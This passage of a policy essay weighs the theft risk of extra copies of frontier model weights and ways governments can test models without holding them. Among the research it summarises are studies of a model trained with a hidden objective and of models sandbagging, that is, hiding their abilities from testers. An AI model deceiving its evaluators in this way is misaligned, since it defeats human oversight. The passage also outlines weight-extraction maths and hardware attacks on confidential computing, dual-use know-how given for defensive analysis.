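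But China also has the best alternatives to theft. Its companies make the leading open models, may have better unreleased ones, and can distil American models. A stolen model might move China forward by three months or less in general ability, though the gain could be larger in hacking. Some of a stolen model's value to a state doesn't depend on the open-weight gap. For example, the state could search the weights for weaknesses while American agencies still use the model.

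### Two readings of a short gap

A short gap between closed models and comparable open ones suggests that another custodian adds less risk. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, revisits his earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April 2026. He expected more cyberattacks, but thought the leak would have sped up existing trends without causing a sudden change. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 seemed to have reached similar ability, and that little public harm had followed in the month after its release. Others had expected much worse, including the podcast host Rob Wiblin, whom Lambert quotes as saying in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states.

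When researchers disclosed a wave of critical software flaws in October, Lambert still largely held his view but wrote that he was nervous about it. His comparison also has a weakness, because defenders had several months to prepare before GLM-5.3 appeared, whereas a leak of Mythos in April would have given them almost no time.

UK AISI stresses that the gap before attackers can download a similar model gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to find and fix flaws. An early theft takes away most of that time. On this reading, a short gap makes early copies the most important to protect, because defenders have few weeks to spare.

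Both readings are consistent with the worked example. If the laboratory holds its copy through the review and the following year, cutting the gap from 200 days to 90 lowers the total expected lead by almost three quarters, from 2.2 days to 0.6. But the share of the risk that comes from the month of review rises from 24% to 44%. An extra custodian can still add a lot of risk before a model is released, but adds little once the model has been on sale for six months.

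The value of a stolen copy therefore depends largely on what the laboratory needs the model for. Scientists who use it for plutonium research could often wait a few months for their copy. Those who test models for new dangers need them before release, so their copies would be the most valuable to a thief.

The gap could also grow. An official quoted by MeriTalk urged AI companies to defend against distillation because it threatens to close the gap between American and Chinese models. If the companies succeed, and distillation matters as much as the three agencies believe, open models may fall further behind. A laboratory's copy that would be worth almost nothing to a thief under a three-month gap could then be worth stealing for much longer.

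## Government study of a model without a further copy

Government testers need a model most when it is new, which is also when a stolen copy is worth most. They add much less theft risk if they can study the model without holding its weights. Current American rules allow this, because they mostly call for developers to provide access and rarely mention weights.

### What American rules ask of developers

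President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, federal agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may volunteer access to these models for the 30-day reviews described earlier. The order sets requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. It does not create a mandatory licence or mention weights.

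"Access" could mean anything from a login to a copy of the weights on hard drives. Agencies might prefer a copy if their tests are secret. The NSA, for example, may not want to send classified questions to a company's servers.

The details are in an unpublished framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has any rule about weights. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House met its 1 August deadline but would not disclose the contents. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. It reportedly exempts lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

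The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has separate testing agreements with five developers. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The early agreements let CAISI's parent agency "receive access to major new models" before and after release, in wording quoted by the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that developers may supply versions with fewer safeguards under the newer agreements. None of these accounts describes a transfer of weights.

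The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would go much further. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would have to join an Energy Department testing programme and, on request, provide whatever the programme needs, which "may include" weights, code and training data. A developer that refused would pay at least $1 million a day and could not legally release the model.

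The bill contains no rule on how the department should protect the weights, how long it may keep them or when it must delete them. It would also let one department collect weights and know-how from every leading developer. But the Energy Secretary could request only what is "necessary" for the programme, so a developer could argue that remote access is enough.

The bill has made little progress. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025. A year later, its sponsors were pressing congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026), and Blumenthal was still urging colleagues at a hearing to support it (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

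Senator Mark Warner's proposed Secure AI Development Act would require a secure testing environment for the most advanced models before deployment (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2026). According to *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, by the law firm King & Spalding, the government would have a right to access but no power to block a release. Warner's approach shows that Congress could make testing compulsory without making the government a custodian of the weights. By 1 October, a Republican objection had blocked Warner's AI safety bill in the Senate (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

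### Seven ways to study a model

The table lists seven arrangements, roughly from least to most exposed. The ratings are rough judgements of what each arrangement would allow if the developer cooperated.

| Arrangement | Behavioural tests | Interpretability | Retraining | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote questions | Yes | No | No | Routine |
| Remote access to the model's internal activity | Yes | Much of it | Yes, through a training service | Works for open models |
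| Government staff at the developer's site | Yes | Yes | Yes | Needs agreements more than new technology |
| Government-controlled room in the developer's data centre | Yes, with classified questions | Yes | Yes | Familiar building methods, but no publicly known case for a frontier model |
| Copy on chips that hide the weights | Yes | With approved programs | With approved programs | On sale, but weak against physical attack |
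| Copy that needs two parties' keys | Yes | Yes, while unlocked | Yes, while unlocked | Mature for stored files |
| Temporary copy, then deletion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Easy to arrange, hard to verify |

### Asking questions remotely

Governments can find serious problems by querying a model remotely. In 2025 CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and found two previously unknown security flaws. An attacker who combined them with a trick for misleading the agent could take over the computer it was using in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

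Questioning a model remotely adds little risk of theft because testers never hold the weights, but the test results still need protection. The Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive model details gathered in federal systems could become a target. For example, a list of questions that defeat a model's safeguards would help criminals who don't have the weights.

Remote questioning can miss what is hidden in a model. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only ask the model questions failed. The training data helped a great deal, so the result doesn't show that access to the weights alone explains their success.

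UK AISI ran a related experiment later that year. One team trained some models to hide their abilities, and another team tried to identify those models. Questioning did not expose a model that convincingly imitated a weaker one. A little further training on a single correct answer to a test task consistently brought out the hidden ability. This training sometimes improved honest models too, so it was better at revealing what a model could do than at proving that the model had hidden it. Testers who worry about hidden abilities therefore have good reason to ask for more than chat access, but they mainly need a way to retrain the model, which they can do without holding the weights.

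### Running experiments on the developer's servers

A developer can let researchers study a model's internal activity remotely. They send a short program to the developer's server, which runs it alongside the model and returns the result. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US government-funded service at Northeastern University, does this for open models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. No leading developer appears to offer outsiders a comparable service for its closed models.

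Retraining can work in a similar way. Since 2025 the American company Thinking Machines has sold a service called Tinker, which lets customers write their own training methods on their own computers while the company's machines update the model. Tinker works with open models and lets customers download the results. A developer offering a similar service for a closed model would have to turn off downloads.

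The new exposure depends on how much data the server returns. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each of which outputs 16,384 numbers for every token of text. At two bytes each, that is about 4.1 megabytes per token. Under RAND's suggested limit of one gigabyte per researcher per month, a researcher could export all of these numbers for about 240 tokens, or fewer than 200 words. If the server instead analyses the numbers and returns a single two-byte score per token, the limit allows 500 million tokens. Most interpretability work is therefore feasible under a strict limit if the analysis runs on the server.

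Without a limit, internal activity can give away the weights. Much of a model consists of steps that multiply a list of numbers x by a table of weights W to produce y = Wx. Suppose a user can see x and y for as many different inputs as x has numbers. Putting the inputs side by side in a table X and the outputs in a table Y gives:

W = YX⁻¹

A text of about 12,000 words could in principle provide enough inputs to work out one table exactly, if each input is a list of 16,384 numbers. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used an ordinary service to recover the entire last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, using detailed information about how likely the models were to choose each word. An interface for government researchers would reveal far more, so the developer would need to check the researchers' programs and limit what those programs return.

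### Working inside the developer's building

Government staff can avoid most of these limits by working at the developer's site. They can revise their code as they work, inspect the weights directly and retrain the model on the developer's machines. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, told senators that the law should require embedded evaluations while companies develop a model and use it internally, according to Roll Call.

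The developer's site and copy already exist, so almost all the new exposure comes from the visitors. Five visiting researchers who can copy the weights add five insiders, but they work under the developer's two-person rules and monitoring, while staff at a laboratory with its own copy would not. The visitors can also study versions of the model saved during training, which a laboratory would have to request one by one.

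Other industries have used resident inspectors for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally stations at least two at each operating nuclear power plant and reassigns them within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. Six AI companies accepted some outside scrutiny in September 2026, when they signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Finding enough researchers who have security clearances and are willing to move may be harder than getting permission.

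For classified work, the government could control a sealed room inside the developer's data centre. The room would have its own machines, guards and locks, and no network connection to the rest of the building. Government staff would bring in their questions, and the developer would bring in the weights under the data centre's existing controls.

Strictly, the machines in the room would hold another copy, and the developer couldn't monitor it as closely as its other copies. But the weights would never leave the site, and an attacker would have to get through the developer's outer security as well as the government's. The draft SL5 standard describes how to build such rooms. The developer could own the drives and remove them after each study, so the government would have nothing to delete.

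Britain tried something similar with telecoms equipment. From 2010 the Chinese company Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury where British staff with high-level security clearances examined its source code. In 2019 the centre's oversight board, chaired by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, reported serious and systematic defects in Huawei's engineering, so Huawei's funding had not prevented criticism. But the centre struggled for years to confirm that the code it examined matched the software running in British networks. A government that studies a model on a developer's machines would face the same difficulty.

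### Chips that hide the weights from their operator

The encrypted hosting described earlier, in which the chip decrypts weights that its operator cannot read, is called confidential computing. The developer has to check that the machine is genuine before releasing the decryption key. When the machine starts, its chips calculate a fingerprint of the software they have loaded and sign it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. If the fingerprint matches one on a list of approved software, the developer's server sends the decryption key directly to the chips, which decrypt the weights in protected memory.

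A laboratory with such a machine could ask the model questions without becoming a full custodian. It could also run interpretability or training programs that the developer had approved, but the developer would have to approve every change to the code.

Relying on the chip to keep out people who can open the cabinet is hard to justify at present. In October 2025 a group of American academics described TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000 to spy on data passing between a server's processor and its memory. They stole the secret keys that Intel processors use to sign fingerprints. On AMD processors they recovered other secret keys, but not the one that signs fingerprints. An attacker with a stolen Intel key can make an unprotected machine look protected, including one that runs AI on NVIDIA chips. The developer's server then sends that machine the key that decrypts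 the weights.

An attacker needs time next to the machine to do this. A guarded laboratory can make that difficult, though a dishonest technician there could still manage it. The experts surveyed for *AI Security Priorities* ranked confidential computing fourth among the field's most important priorities and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth, which suggests they regard neither as finished. For now, confidential computing is a useful extra layer for a copy that already has good physical protection, but it is a poor reason to accept a less secure site.

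### Keys held by two parties

A developer can also divide a decryption key so that neither it nor the laboratory can unlock the weights alone. The usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, treats the key K as a point on a line:

f(x) = K + ax

The developer picks a at random, keeps f(1) and gives f(2) to the laboratory, doing all the arithmetic modulo a large prime number. Two points determine the line, and its value at x = 0 is K. One point reveals nothing about K, because a line through it exists for every possible value of K. More complicated curves allow other rules, such as letting any three of seven people recover K. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, requires three of seven trusted people to attend before it uses the master key that protects web addresses.

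This almost removes the risk to a stored copy. If a thief has a 0.5% chance a year of robbing the laboratory and a 3% chance of stealing the developer's half of the key, and the thefts are independent, the chance of both is 0.015%. A thief who can steal the developer's half can probably steal the developer's own copy of the model anyway. The method also suits an air-gapped site better than sending keys over a network, because a cleared employee of the developer can carry its half in on a small device.

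The protection stops when the model runs, because the chips then hold the full key and the weights. If researchers unlock the model for 200 hours a year, it is exposed only about 2% of the time, but an intruder already inside the network can wait for those hours. Some methods run a model without ever bringing the secrets together, but they are extremely slow. In 2023 one such system, PUMA, took about five minutes to produce one token from a model with seven billion weights. Later systems are faster, but they seem unlikely to be practical soon for a model more than a hundred times larger.

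Divided keys therefore suit a laboratory that uses its copy only occasionally. The developer could also end the arrangement simply by destroying its half of the key, but this works only if nobody copied the weights or the full key while the model was unlocked.

### Borrowing a copy and deleting it

A temporary copy allows every kind of research while the laboratory holds it, and holding it only briefly lowers the risk of theft. The main difficulty is showing afterward that the laboratory kept nothing.

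In 2010 the computer scientists Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a partial solution, which is to fill a device's whole memory with random data and then have the device compute a short code that depends on all of it. If the device has no spare memory, it can produce the correct code only by overwriting whatever it held before. Sending the random data to a machine with ten terabytes of storage would take about 22 hours at one gigabit per second.

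This proves that one machine no longer holds the weights, but not that the owner has no copy on a disconnected drive or in undeclared storage. The best available evidence combines several steps. The developer lends the laboratory its own sealed drives, each side keeps records of every copy, a device at the network's edge limits what data can leave, and both sides watch the drives being destroyed at the end. Existing equipment can do all of this, but the developer has to insist on it before delivery.

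### When the government should have a full copy

Supporters of a full copy argue that the government cannot judge a company independently while the company controls access to the model. A developer could cut testers off, watch which questions they ask or show them a different model from the one it sells. Officials would also not want their ability to test a dangerous model to depend on their relations with its developer, which can deteriorate quickly. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company resisted demands to loosen safeguards on military use, and several lawsuits followed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

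A legal right to access, which Warner's bill attempts to create, would solve much of this. To stop a developer from switching models, the government could record a fingerprint of the weights it tests and require the machines that serve customers to report the same one. This could work once the chips can be trusted to report the fingerprint accurately. Even with a full copy, the government would still depend on the developer to choose which model to send, and could not tell from the copy whether the company was running a more dangerous one internally. Inspectors at the developer's site would have a much better chance of finding out.

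Some people want assessors to be independent of the government agencies as well. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the executive order because the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. It proposes outside assessment by research centres that work for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, and notes that they already have secure facilities. If each of the four centres it names received its own copy and was as secure as the hardened laboratory in the earlier example, together they would add about 1.7 percentage points to the yearly chance of theft. The four could avoid most of that added risk by taking turns in one secure room.

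A stronger argument for a further copy is that classified questions must stay secret. A question about how to build a nuclear weapon can reveal what the person asking already knows, so officials can't type it into a commercial service. But a new copy is often unnecessary, because some models are already on classified systems. The Washington Examiner lists seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, that have agreed to let the Pentagon use their AI models there. Testers from another agency could use one of those copies, much as scientists from Livermore and Sandia share the copy at Los Alamos.

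Officials can also turn some secrets into material that a company is allowed to see. In 2025 the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation was heading towards nuclear weapons, and the company used the list to build a filter. In early tests on artificial conversations, the filter caught about 95% of the harmful ones without flagging any harmless ones.

Confidential computing could eventually hide the government's test questions from the developer and the model's weights from the government. In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined tried this with UK AISI and Anthropic, using a small public model and public questions in place of the real ones. The government is unlikely to trust the method with nuclear secrets soon. For an unreleased model that is not yet on any classified system, the realistic choices are a secure room at the developer's site or a temporary copy. If no room is ready,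 the government needs a copy, but only until the tests end.

Researchers who want to run any experiment they like on a model also have a case, since a list of approved experiments can't include ones nobody has invented yet. Much of this work can start on open models, which are only a few months behind closed models in general ability. A laboratory could develop a new interpretability method on Kimi K3.1 Pro, then send two or three people to a developer's site to try it on a closed model. This doesn't work for studying abilities that open models lack, and a large research group might need more of the developer's chips than the company is willing to spare.

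A full copy is hardest to avoid when the government wants to retrain a model on secret data. Weapons scientists might do this to learn how much a foreign state with its own nuclear data could gain from a stolen model. The retrained weights could contain nuclear secrets, so the developer could not keep them. The work might also take longer than a secure room at a company can be reserved, so a classified laboratory is the natural place to do it. The retrained weights would be worth more to a spy than the originals, and no open model would ever contain the same secrets.
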